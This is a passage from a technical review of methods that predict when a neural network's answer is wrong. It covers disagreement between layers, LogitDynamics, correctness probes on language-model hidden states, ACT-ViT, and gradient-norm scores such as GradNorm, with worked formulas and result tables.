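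Earlier layers also disagree with the last layer when the last layer is right. A majority vote over all layers classified only 69.8% of the CIFAR-100 images correctly, while the best single layer reached 90.5%. A meta-model therefore has to learn which disagreements indicate an error. Di Salvo and colleagues found that recovery was higher in collections where many layers contributed corrections, and lower where pairs of wrong layers had very different logits. They conclude that the layers act as slightly different readings of a shared signal rather than as independent classifiers. The number of classes may explain some of this pattern, since every layer makes some corrections by luck in a two-class task.

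In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) turned disagreement between layers into an error score. They attached six internal classifiers to a convolutional network, at points between about 15% and 90% of its total computation. In their main example, a frozen VGG-16 network classified small images from 200 classes with 59% accuracy. At least one classifier, internal or final, was right on 75% of the images. So at least one internal classifier was right on 16 of every 41 images the network got wrong, or about 39%.

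Their "confusion" score adds up the differences between the final probabilities F(x) and those of each internal classifier F_i(x):

confusion(x) = Σᵢ ‖F(x) − F_i(x)‖₁

The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. If the final probabilities for deer, horse and dog are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and an internal classifier gives 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, that classifier contributes 0.36 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.72. A classifier contributes 0 if its probabilities match the final ones exactly, and at most 2. Kaya and colleagues then rescale the total using its mean and standard deviation on the training images.

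After rescaling, confusion averaged −0.29 for correct answers and 0.71 for wrong ones. Of the network's 4,135 errors, 228 (5.5%) had lower confusion than the average correct answer, while 980 (24%) had higher confidence than the average correct answer.

The result is promising, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Correct answers had an average confidence of 0.93 with a maximum of 1, so more than half of them may lie above their average. A threshold at the average may therefore flag a different share of correct answers for each score. The AUROC would allow a fair comparison, but Kaya and colleagues did not report it. They also compared confusion only with raw confidence, not with a meta-model trained on the final probabilities.

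*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) measures how early in a network's layers its final answer can be predicted. At each layer, it classifies an image by the labels of the 30 training images with the most similar hidden states. The image's "prediction depth" is the earliest layer from which this classification always matches the network's final answer. The paper treats this depth as a measure of difficulty, with easy images needing only a few layers. An error score based on depth may therefore mostly measure how hard the image is.

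### Following the top classes through a vision transformer

LogitDynamics combines class scores from many layers with measures of how much the leading class changes. Beigelman and Freiman attached a linear class probe, which they call a head, to each of the last L blocks of a large vision transformer. From each head and from the transformer's own output, they took the logit of the class that the transformer finally predicts and the logits of its K strongest rivals, which gives (L + 1)(K + 1) inputs. These inputs are not tied to particular classes, because the strongest rival may be a horse for one photograph and a truck for another.

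They added seven "dynamics" features, most of which depend only on the sequence of top classes. Suppose there are five heads followed by the final output, and three photographs end with the answer "deer":

- Photograph A: dog, deer, deer, deer, deer, deer
- Photograph B: horse, deer, horse, deer, deer, deer
- Photograph C: horse, horse, horse, horse, horse, deer

The switch rate is the share of the five steps at which the top class changes. The commitment depth is (ℓ* − 1) / L, where ℓ* is the first position from which the top class stays equal to the final one. For photograph B, ℓ* is 4, so the commitment depth is 3/5.

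| Feature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Commitment depth | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Share of positions with the most common top class | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Entropy of the top classes | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Number of different top classes | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Photographs A and C differ only in commitment depth. The prediction for A becomes "deer" almost at once and stays there, while the prediction for C changes to "deer" only at the final output, after none of the heads predicted it. The other features are the same for both photographs because they don't depend on where in the sequence the prediction changes or which class comes last.

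The two remaining features use the K highest-scoring classes at each head. One counts how many different classes ever enter the top K. The other measures how similar the top K are at neighbouring heads, with more weight on high-scoring classes, and averages this over all neighbouring pairs. For K = 2, suppose one head gives weights of 0.7 to deer and 0.3 to horse, and the next gives 0.6 to deer and 0.4 to dog. They share only deer, and the smaller of its two weights is 0.6, so the similarity is 0.6 / (1 + 1 − 0.6) = 0.43.

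A linear classifier then predicts errors from all these inputs. Beigelman and Freiman compared it with scores based on the final output and with two methods that use hidden states directly. One is a linear correctness probe, and the other, ACT-ViT, is a small transformer that processes hidden states from many layers and positions. The table gives the AUPRC on three image collections.

| Error predictor | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
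|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.203 | 0.069 | 0.445 |
| Entropy of the final probabilities | 0.577 | 0.397 | 0.704 |
| Gap between the top two final logits | 0.547 | 0.420 | 0.673 |
| Linear classifier on the top final logits | 0.610 | 0.416 | 0.728 |
| Linear correctness probe on a hidden state | 0.542 | 0.305 | 0.574 |
| ACT-ViT | 0.539 | 0.174 | 0.572 |
| LogitDynamics | 0.646 | 0.443 | 0.723 |

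LogitDynamics scored 0.036 higher than the best competing method on ImageNet and 0.023 higher on CIFAR-100, but 0.005 lower on Places365, a scene dataset. The ImageNet result is the most reliable because its test set contained about 1,500 errors. The CIFAR-100 test set had 1,500 images and about 100 errors, so a few images could account for the difference. The correctness probe did worse than simple scores from the final output on CIFAR-100 and Places365. In this experiment, hidden states helped only after the heads had converted them into class scores.

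In an ablation, Beigelman and Freiman removed the dynamics features and kept the logits from each layer. When training and test images came from the same collection, including the dynamics features lowered the AUPRC by 0.011 on average, so switch rates and commitment depths don't explain the advantage in the table. The logits from the heads already contain much of the same information, since another class that overtakes the predicted class also has a higher logit.

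### Transfer to other collections and the cost in labels

The dynamics features were more useful when the collection changed. When Beigelman and Freiman trained each error predictor on one collection and tested it on the other two, these features raised the AUPRC by 0.016 on average. The change also reduced LogitDynamics' performance less than that of the other methods they compared, and much less than that of the correctness probe and ACT-ViT. A plausible reason is that a late change of the top class can mean the same thing for animals and street scenes, while a direction in the hidden state that marks difficult animals may be irrelevant to street scenes.

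But the test was easier than predicting errors on an unknown collection, because it used new heads trained on the new collection's labeled images and inputs rescaled using its training images. Only the final linear classifier was carried over. New heads are unavoidable when the classes change, since a head for 100 classes can't score 365. Still, someone with thousands of labeled images from the new collection could also run the base model on them, record its errors and train a new error predictor. The result supports reusing the final classifier when there are enough labels to train the heads, but it is little evidence of how well the method would work on photographs from a new source without labels.

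The heads need many labels even for a single dataset. The published split of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images uses 34,000 to train the heads, about 6,400 to fit the error predictor, 2,100 for tuning and 7,500 for testing. The CIFAR-100 split uses about 5,950 of the 10,000 images for the heads and 1,900 for the error predictor. A classifier on the final logits needs no heads, so only LogitDynamics used the 34,000 ImageNet labels.

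These labels could help in two ways that have little to do with depth. First, a rival method could use the same images as extra examples of right and wrong answers, which would give it about 40,000 examples instead of 6,400. That would probably do little for a linear classifier with a handful of inputs, but it could help a more flexible black-box model or a correctness probe with many more weights to fit. Second, the heads are new classifiers, trained on images that the base model was not trained on. Even the predictions of a single head on the last block might differ from the base model's in useful ways, much as retraining only the output layer helped Shen and colleagues detect unfamiliar images.

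The published results can't separate these effects, so the new labels could account for anything from none to all of the 0.036 gain on ImageNet. The clean-label experiment of Chen and colleagues is some evidence that they don't account for all of it. Their probes also learned from 10,000 new class labels, but the boosted white-box model only tied with the black-box one. However, the task was easier and the network much smaller. A direct test would train one new head on the last block with all 34,000 images and add its logits to those of the base model. Any further gain from heads on the lower blocks would then be due to depth. Beigelman and Freiman tried L = 1, which is close to this test, but their table reports only the setting that did best on validation data.

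Language models can provide class-like scores at every layer without training heads. *TRACE* (2026) uses the logit lens, which applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix to the hidden state at each layer. This gives a probability for every token at each layer, which the method uses to score each candidate answer. It uses these scores to correct answers rather than to predict errors, but a meta-model could take them as input. The logit lens is less suitable for some vision models. Di Salvo and colleagues note that in models trained to match images with text, the final projection can work much worse on earlier layers, because training fits it only to the last one.

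## Correctness probes trained directly on hidden states

A correctness probe takes a hidden state of the base model and predicts whether the model's answer is right. With class probes, a meta-model must still work out from the predicted classes whether the final answer is right. A correctness probe predicts this directly. It is usually a logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

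Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Suppose h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −1) and b = 0.2. The weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.0, so p = 0.73 and the error score is 1 − p = 0.27.

The probe needs no list of classes, so it also works for language models, whose answers can be any text. The usual recipe is:

1. Run the frozen base model on questions with known answers.
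2. For each question, store the hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
3. Grade the model's own answer as right or wrong.
4. Fit w and b to predict the grades.
5. Repeat this for other layers, choose the best layer on separate data, and measure the AUROC on questions that played no part in the fitting or the choice.

A linear probe works well only if right and wrong answers differ along the same direction in the hidden state whatever the class, so it is bad at predicting errors on inputs that fall between two classes. Suppose one direction runs from −3 for clear horses to 3 for clear deer. The classifier makes most of its errors near 0, but a linear probe's score can only rise or fall along the direction, so it can't give the middle the highest predicted risk of error. Softmax confidence can identify these inputs because it is lowest where the two logits are equal. This may help explain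 why linear correctness probes did worse than simple output scores in Beigelman and Freiman's tests on vision transformers.

### Image classifiers

In *Predicting the Accuracy of Neural Networks from Final and Intermediate Layer Outputs*, DeChant, Han and Lipson (2019) trained a second network to predict a base network's errors from either its final output or one of its intermediate layers. These predictions were 65% to 85% accurate across many tasks and base networks, but these figures are hard to interpret without the base networks' error rates.

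*Perceptron Theory Can Predict the Accuracy of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that DeChant and colleagues found the last hidden layer and the output layer most useful for predicting errors. So the intermediate layers held information about errors, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer them to the output. Because each meta-model used a single layer, the results also can't show whether combining an intermediate layer with the output would improve prediction.

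The Dirichlet meta-model of Shen and colleagues takes features from up to four points in the frozen network. A small linear layer compresses the features from each point, and a final layer turns the compressed features into one positive number per class, α₁ to α_K. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. The average probability of class c is α_c / α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the α's. A larger α₀ means the distribution is more concentrated around the average.

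For deer, horse and dog, the outputs (6.6, 2.4, 1.0) and (66, 24, 10) both give average probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The second output gives a much narrower distribution, which suggests more evidence for these probabilities. Shen and colleagues used such differences to detect unfamiliar images, but they used only the average probabilities to find errors, so both outputs would get the same error score.

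The table compares the highest average probability with the base model's confidence.

| Dataset | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, Dirichlet | AUPRC, confidence | AUPRC, Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.967 | 0.974 | 0.394 | 0.445 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.921 | 0.922 | 0.466 | 0.542 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.868 | 0.858 | 0.657 | 0.682 |

The AUROC barely changed on CIFAR-10 and fell on CIFAR-100, while the AUPRC rose on all three datasets. The gain in AUPRC is hard to attribute to better error prediction, because the meta-model is a new classifier tested on predicting its own errors. If it makes more errors than the base model, its chance-level AUPRC is also higher. The meta-model was also trained on the true classes of the images rather than on labels marking answers as right or wrong, so it only resembles a correctness probe.

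### Other people's statements and the model's own answers

In 2022, researchers gave language models an extra output that estimated the probability that the model could answer a question. They graded 30 sampled answers to each trivia question and used the grades as training labels. In a 52-billion-parameter model, this output separated new questions that the model usually got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.86. The estimate also responded to information in the prompt, rising from 18% to 78% for a question about a state's rodeo hall of fame when the researchers put the relevant encyclopedia article before it. Because they retrained the whole model along with the new output, the experiment shows what a model can learn to predict about its answers, but is weaker evidence of what its hidden states contained beforehand.

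In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a frozen language model's hidden state at the last token. They used 6,084 statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by swapping facts between table rows, which produced sentences like "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". When they trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, its average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing.

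The same kind of probe did worse on statements that OPT itself had written. Azaria and Mitchell had human judges check 245 of them, and about half were true, but the probe rated about 70% as true. Its accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.76. A stricter threshold, chosen on some of these statements, raised the accuracy on the others to between 65% and 71%.

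One reason to expect such a drop is that OPT wrote the most probable next word at each step, so its false statements were plausible under its own predictions, unlike a random wrong atomic number. A probe that mainly detects implausible statements could do well on the swapped facts and miss many of the model's own errors. The model's statements were also less clearly true or false. The judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter.

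They avoided training on the model's own statements because the probe might then learn which kinds of statement the model tends to get wrong, and they wanted to know whether the model represents truth in general. An error predictor benefits from learning the model's typical mistakes, so the recipe grades the model's own answers.

### Predicting whether code will work before the model writes it

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) applied the recipe to 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. The base model, Qwen3-4B, has 36 layers, and each hidden state contains 2,560 numbers. Di Cicco stored the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. The label was whether the model's first attempt passed the task's automated tests, which it did on 40% of tasks.

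The probe predicted these results with an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits of the tasks into 80% training and 20% test. The reported 95% interval of ±0.008 reflects only the variation between splits of the same 444 tasks, so the uncertainty for a new collection of tasks is larger.

Each training set had about 355 tasks, far fewer than the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state. A straight line can separate three points in a plane however they are labeled, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. Similarly, a linear probe in 2,560 dimensions can usually separate up to 2,561 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training tasks would therefore not show that the probe had learned to predict correctness. It might only have fit chance patterns in those tasks, in which case it would do badly on new ones.

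Di Cicco limited this overfitting with principal component analysis and a penalty on the probe's weights. The analysis replaced the 2,560 numbers with fewer by keeping the directions that account for 95% of the variation among the training vectors. The penalty, on the sum of the squared weights, discourages the logistic regression from relying heavily on any direction without good evidence. Of the five penalties tried, the strongest was chosen most often. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, kept fewer directions, only 16, for a set of 784 questions. Azaria and Mitchell checked for overfitting by shuffling their labels. Accuracy on the training statements fell from 86% to 62.5%, so their probe could not simply memorise them.

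Longer prompts may describe harder tasks, so the probe could be predicting failure from length. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, and more flexible models of length did no better. To correct for it, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to each number h_j in the hidden state as a function of the prompt length L, and kept only the remainder:

r_j = h_j − (a_j + c_j L)

A probe on these remainders still reached 0.842. The subtraction removes only linear effects of length, but even flexible models that use only length score much lower, so length can't explain most of the result.

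However, length is a weak baseline, because many other properties of a prompt could predict failure. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) included a stronger one, a linear classifier on the words in the prompt that gives more weight to rare words. They also stored the hidden state before the model began its answer. The table shows the average AUROC over three mathematics datasets for predicting whether a single answer was right, and the AUROC on LiveCodeBench for predicting whether at least one of five attempts passed.

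| Base model and task | Linear probe | Words in the prompt | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, LiveCodeBench | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, LiveCodeBench | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

On LiveCodeBench, the probe beats a baseline using prompt length by nearly 0.3, but beats one using the prompt's words by about 0.05. Di Cicco used a different base model and did not test a word baseline, so the probe's lead over one is unknown in that setting, but the comparison with length alone probably overstates the hidden state's advantage.

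### Before or after the answer

Predicting an error before the model answers can save the computation needed to produce the answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose which of several models should answer each question. On a set of mathematics problems, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. *HALP* (2026) tested early predictions on eight models that answer questions about images. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the question predicted hallucinations, or false content in the answers, with an AUROC above 0.89 for seven of the models. With suitable thresholds, it flagged 57% to 80% of the hallucinations, and roughly half of its warnings were correct. Predictions from the image encoder's features, before the language model had processed them, were less precise.

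When a model samples several answers to the same prompt at random, a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones, because that state is the same for all of them. Hidden states taken during or after the answer can differ. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compared only answers to the same question and reported that ACT-ViT, which uses hidden states from the whole answer, had an AUROC of 0.79 on one dataset and 0.85 on another. A probe on the prompt alone would score 0.5 in this comparison.

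Early predictions also became less accurate when the model reasoned for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics at three levels of reasoning effort, taking the most common of five answers. From the lowest to the highest level, the share of correct answers rose from 87% to 92%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, possibly because more of the outcome depends on steps the model has not yet taken. Probes applied later, while the model reasons or uses tools, can draw on information from those steps.

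After the model has answered, the best token to probe varies between models. *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca et al., 2025) tested probes at the first three and last three tokens of each answer, for three language models and five datasets. Averaged over the datasets, the first token was better than the last for Mistral-7B (an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.78), the last was much better for Qwen2.5-7B (0.86 against 0.78), and the two were about equal for Llama-3-8B. The paper also cites earlier evidence that the strongest signal can lie at the exact words of the answer, such as a name in the middle of a sentence. Finding those words may require further queries to a language model.

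### Which layer, and how complex a probe

Correctness in language models doesn't become steadily easier to predict with depth, unlike the classes in Alain and Bengio's image classifier, which became easier to separate in deeper layers. For Llama 2, Azaria and Mitchell got 83% accuracy from layer 16 of 32 but only 71% from the last layer. They suggest that the last layer is mainly devoted to choosing the next token. For OPT, layer 20 was best on the prepared statements and layer 28 on the statements OPT wrote itself, and they could not explain the change.

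The best layer also depends on the base model. On questions about film roles, Bar-Shalom and colleagues found the strongest signal near the middle of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, but in the final layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Using Mistral's best layer and token for either of the other models lowered AUROC by about 0.07 compared with using that model's own best layer and token. Di Cicco tested only the top eight of 36 layers and found little difference among them, with average AUROCs between 0.873 and 0.878 on validation data.

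Trying many layers and reporting the best test score makes a probe look better than it is, because some layers will do well by luck. Di Cicco avoided this with nested cross-validation, dividing the tasks 50 times into a training set (80%) and a test set (20%). Within each training set, Di Cicco compared every combination of layer and penalty by five-fold cross-validation, fitting on four parts and scoring on the fifth. Di Cicco then refitted the best combination on the full training set and tested it once on the test set. Layer 30 was chosen in 16 of the 50 divisions and layer 29 in 13, which suggests that the differences between them were mostly noise. Kazei warns that a probe chosen from 29 layers can show a small advantage over a baseline chosen from fewer options even if the hidden states contain no useful signal.

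More complex probes don't always outperform linear ones. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared linear probes with small neural networks, which can capture nonlinear combinations of the numbers in the hidden state. The neural network raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76 for GPT-OSS-20B at the highest reasoning level, but lowered it from 0.91 to 0.56, close to guessing, for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. On most of the mathematics tests, the two kinds of probe scored within about 0.03 of each other. With a few hundred or a few thousand graded answers, a linear probe is the safer starting point, and a more complex one is worth using only if it does better on validation data.

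### One vector or the whole array

A language model produces a hidden state at every layer for every token, but a probe on a single vector uses only one of them. *Beyond Token Probes* introduced ACT-ViT, which uses the whole array of hidden states. It treats the array like an image, with layers as rows, tokens as columns, and the numbers in each hidden state in place of a pixel's colour values.

An array of hidden states from 50 layers and 512 tokens, with 4,096 numbers per state, takes up about 0.2 gigabytes. To reduce this, ACT-ViT first combines neighbouring layers into eight groups, keeping the largest value in the group for each number in the hidden state. With up to 100 answer tokens, this still leaves about 3.3 million numbers per answer. A linear map, shared by all positions, then shortens each vector, and a small vision transformer uses attention to combine information across layers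 and tokens into one prediction. Attention lets it weight positions differently in different answers.

The table averages the published AUROCs over the five datasets.

| Error predictor | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability, no training | 0.588 | 0.660 | 0.704 |
| Linear probe, layer and token chosen on validation data | 0.798 | 0.817 | 0.859 |
| Ordinary neural network on the whole array | 0.762 | 0.778 | 0.836 |
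| ACT-ViT, trained separately for each model and dataset | 0.818 | 0.825 | 0.890 |
| ACT-ViT, trained on all models and datasets together | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.896 |

The ordinary neural network did worse than a linear probe trained on a single vector, although it received far more information. Its inputs vastly outnumbered the roughly 10,000 graded answers available for a typical dataset. ACT-ViT largely avoids this problem by using the same weights at every position.

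When trained on one model and dataset at a time, ACT-ViT beat the selected linear probe in 11 of 15 cases, and its average AUROC was about 0.02 higher. Training it on all the models and datasets together added about another 0.01, but also gave it far more graded answers than any linear probe had. Joint training can help when labels are scarce. On one question-answering dataset, the jointly trained version needed about 1,000 graded answers from Mistral-7B to surpass a linear probe trained on 10,000. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also adapted ACT-ViT to a language model it had not been trained on by fitting only a new linear map. The adapted version beat the linear probe in 13 of 15 cases.

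How the data is split can matter more than these gains. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* retested ACT-ViT on a multilingual question-answering dataset. ACT-ViT's AUROC was 0.90 when answers to the same question could appear in both training and test data, and 0.84 when all the test questions were new. The paper's own detector, LOTUS, still outperformed ACT-ViT on new questions.

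Other methods summarise the array more compactly. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) also uses hidden states from every layer, while *ActMap* (2026) condenses an answer's activations to 96 kibibytes, compared with 6.25 mebibytes for one ACT-ViT input. When storage is limited, a single vector loses fairly little accuracy if there are enough labels to choose a good position.

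### Whether the model uses the information

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information that predicts errors, but not that the model uses this information when it answers. In Di Cicco's experiment, for example, the hidden states varied with prompt length, and removing this variation lowered the probe's AUROC. This doesn't show that longer prompts cause the model to write worse code.

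To test whether a model uses a direction in its hidden state, researchers can change the state along that direction and see whether the output changes. Kazei ran this test on a related probe, which predicts whether a model is about to refuse a question or give a wrong answer. For Qwen3-1.7B, a probe on the state before the model's first word was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best predictor based on the prompt. Pushing the state along the probe's direction made most of the wrong answers begin like refusals.

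But only about a third of those answers went on to be real refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing the hidden state, produced the same share. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the answer begins rather than the knowledge behind it. The probe's direction is also not the only one that works this way. Two others, found by different methods, had much the same effect, though they were at least 50 degrees from the probe's direction and from each other.

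Di Cicco's experiment includes no such intervention, so it can't show that Qwen3-4B uses any estimate of its own success before it writes code. A probe can still predict errors from a signal that the model doesn't use. But if the probe relies on something that merely accompanies errors in the training questions, such as a topic or style of wording, it may fail when the questions change.

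## Gradients as features

A gradient shows how a network's loss would change if each of its weights changed slightly. During training, the network's designers compute the loss from the true class and use the gradient to adjust the weights. For a new photograph nobody knows the true class, so a gradient-based error predictor puts the predicted class in its place:

1. Run the frozen network on the photograph and record its answer, such as "deer".
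2. Compute the loss as if "deer" were the true label. This loss is L = −log p(ŷ), where p(ŷ) is the network's confidence.
3. Work backwards from the last layer to the first, computing the gradient of L for each layer's weights. This is the backward pass, or backpropagation.
4. Reduce each layer's gradient to one or a few numbers, such as the sum of its absolute values (its L1 norm), and give these to a meta-model. The weights stay as they were.

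If the network's confidence in its answer is exactly 1, the loss can't fall and the gradient is zero. A large gradient means the weights would have to change a lot for the network to fit its own answer. *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* (Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2018) calls this "re-learning stress" and treats it as a sign of uncertainty.

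### The gradient of the last layer

The last layer computes the logits z = Wh + b from the last hidden state h. Let p be the vector of probabilities and y the one-hot vector for the predicted class, with a 1 for that class and 0 for the others. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is p − y. This derivative is (−0.34, 0.24, 0.10) for the deer photograph, which has probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

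Each weight W_kj multiplies h_j and adds the result to logit k, so its derivative is (p_k − y_k)h_j. The whole gradient is therefore an outer product, a table of every entry of one vector times every entry of the other:

∂L/∂W = (p − y)hᵀ

The L1 norm of an outer product is the product of the two L1 norms. In p − y, the predicted class contributes 1 − p(ŷ), and the other classes' probabilities add up to the same amount. So

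‖∂L/∂W‖₁ = 2(1 − p(ŷ)) ‖h‖₁

Suppose the network has a confidence of 0.9 on each of two photographs, and their hidden states have L1 norms of 50 and 20. The gradient norms are 2 × 0.1 × 50 = 10 and 2 × 0.1 × 20 = 4. The first photograph is therefore ranked as riskier by gradient norm, despite the equal confidence, purely because its hidden state is larger.

This norm adds only the size of h to the information in the confidence. Including that size improves the ranking only if, among answers with similar confidence, those with larger hidden states are more often wrong, and it makes the ranking worse if they are more often right. A meta-model that receives the confidence and ‖h‖₁ separately can learn which is the case, and computing these two inputs needs no backward pass.

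Using a different norm changes little. The Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares, also splits into a factor from p − y and a factor from h. The factor from p − y depends slightly on how the network divides the remaining probability. It is 0.43 for the deer photograph, but would be 0.48 if the network gave all of the remaining 0.34 to horse.

### Gradient norms on misclassified images

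Oberdiek and colleagues tested gradient norms on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They trained ten small convolutional networks on digits, each with its own random split of the data into 60,000 training, 20,000 validation and 200,000 test images. They computed the gradient for the predicted class and summarised it with seven statistics, including the L1 and Euclidean norms, the minimum and the maximum.

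The norm of the gradient over all layers detected misclassified digits with an AUROC of 0.978, the same as plain confidence. Meta-models that combined statistics from separate layers did no better. Logistic regression on these statistics and the entropy of the output probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) scored between 0.948 and 0.978, depending on the penalty on its weights, and a small neural network scored 0.946.

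The results were slightly better on unfamiliar images. The best logistic regression separated letters from correctly classified digits with an AUROC of 0.893, compared with 0.884 for entropy and 0.876 for confidence. On greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, entropy alone was best.

Oberdiek and colleagues then added a few unfamiliar images, labeled as errors, to the training data of the neural-network meta-model. With 200 images of random noise, its AUROC on five unfamiliar collections combined rose from 0.806 to 0.955. After they also added 200 photographs and 200 characters from other alphabets, it reached 0.966, compared with 0.960 for entropy. But some of the test images came from the same collections as the added ones. On notMNIST, a collection of letters in many fonts that supplied no training images, the meta-model reached 0.949 and entropy 0.954. The meta-model's small overall advantage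 may therefore not carry over to new kinds of image.

*GraN* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) adds a second run of the network on a slightly blurred copy of the image. It computes the loss from the probabilities for the blurred copy, but uses the network's answer for the original as the label. Suppose blurring lowers the probability of "deer" from 0.66 to 0.40. The factor 2(1 − p) in the last layer's norm then rises from 0.68 to 1.20. The gradient therefore also reflects how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the image. Logistic regression turns the L1 norms of all the layers' gradients into a probability of error.

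Lust and Condurache compared GraN with LID, a detector that measures distances between an image's hidden states and those of 100 training images. GraN detected ordinary errors better on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.893 against 0.873, and on photographs of house numbers, with 0.919 against 0.835. LID was better on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with 0.974 against 0.933. On CIFAR-10, GraN took 0.5% of LID's computing time and needed 35 parameters, while LID had to store about 307,000 numbers. Storing LID's hidden states in advance would narrow the gap in computing time, but GraN would still take less than half as long.

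The 0.02 advantage on CIFAR-10 could easily be due to chance, because the detector's test set contained only about 250 errors. The classifier got about 1,250 of the 10,000 test images wrong, and a fifth of those errors went into the detector's test set.

A bigger problem is that Lust and Condurache did not report how well plain confidence did. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues and of Shen and colleagues, confidence alone scored higher on CIFAR-10 than GraN did in Lust and Condurache's. The networks were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they give little reason to think that GraN improves on confidence. A black-box meta-model could also use the blurred copy by comparing the probabilities before and after blurring. Lust and Condurache found that blurring improved GraN but was not essential.

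### The dispute over GradNorm

The best-known gradient score for image classifiers detects unfamiliar images rather than errors. In GradNorm, Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, replace the predicted class with a uniform target that gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C. The last layer's gradient then has the L1 norm

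‖h‖₁ × Σₖ |pₖ − 1/C|

The sum measures how far the probabilities are from uniform. With three classes, it is 0.65 for the deer photograph and would be zero if all three classes were equally likely. A high score indicates a familiar image.

Huang and colleagues derived this factorisation and presented it as the method's strength, because it combines information from the hidden state and the output. They tested the method on an ImageNet classifier with four collections of unfamiliar images. The average AUROC was 0.747 for the size of the hidden state, 0.817 for the output factor and 0.863 for their product, compared with 0.793 for plain confidence.

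Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, drew a different conclusion from the same formula. They argued that a score that just multiplies two easily computed numbers is no evidence that gradients contain special information. They tested this on six pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets drawn from handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. On average, the output factor alone scored 0.935 and the full gradient score 0.906, so multiplying by the size of the hidden state made detection worse.

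On ImageNet the order was reversed, with 0.864 for the gradient score and 0.816 for the output factor. The hidden state therefore helped on the harder task, but a gradient was still unnecessary, because Igoe and colleagues reached 0.879 without a backward pass by multiplying ‖h‖₁ by log Σ exp(z), the energy score with its sign reversed.

Including the lower layers' gradients reduced the score, even though an unfamiliar image might require the network to learn new features there. Huang and colleagues got 0.863 from the last layer's gradient and 0.811 from the gradient of all layers. On the six smaller pairs, Igoe and colleagues got 0.906 and 0.892 respectively for the same score. Igoe and colleagues also tried a loss that included one training image from each class, so that the weights couldn't fit the new image simply by making every output more uniform. If gradients detect a need for new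 features, the lower layers should matter more under this loss, but the last layer scored 0.925 and the whole network 0.787.

Igoe and colleagues are right about the last layer, where the score can be computed directly from h and the probabilities. However, all of this evidence concerns unfamiliar images. Neither paper tested whether these scores can find a classifier's errors on ordinary photographs of the classes it knows.

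When Huang and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, GradNorm wrongly accepted 46% of the photographs in the SUN scene collection. The same kind of score wrongly accepted about 95% when the target was the predicted class, which is no better than guessing. This is a concern for error prediction, which usually uses the predicted class as its target.

The two formulas suggest why. Familiar images tended to have larger hidden states and more concentrated probabilities. With a uniform target, both properties raise the score. With the predicted class as the target, a larger hidden state raises the gradient norm but higher confidence lowers it, so the two effects partly cancel. This cancellation could also occur in error prediction if correct answers tend to have larger hidden states than wrong ones.

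### Lower layers and direction

In a lower layer, the gradient contains something that the last hidden state and the probabilities don't directly provide. For a fully connected layer k with input h_(k−1), it is

∂L/∂W_k = δ_k h_(k−1)ᵀ, with δ_k = J_kᵀ(p − y)

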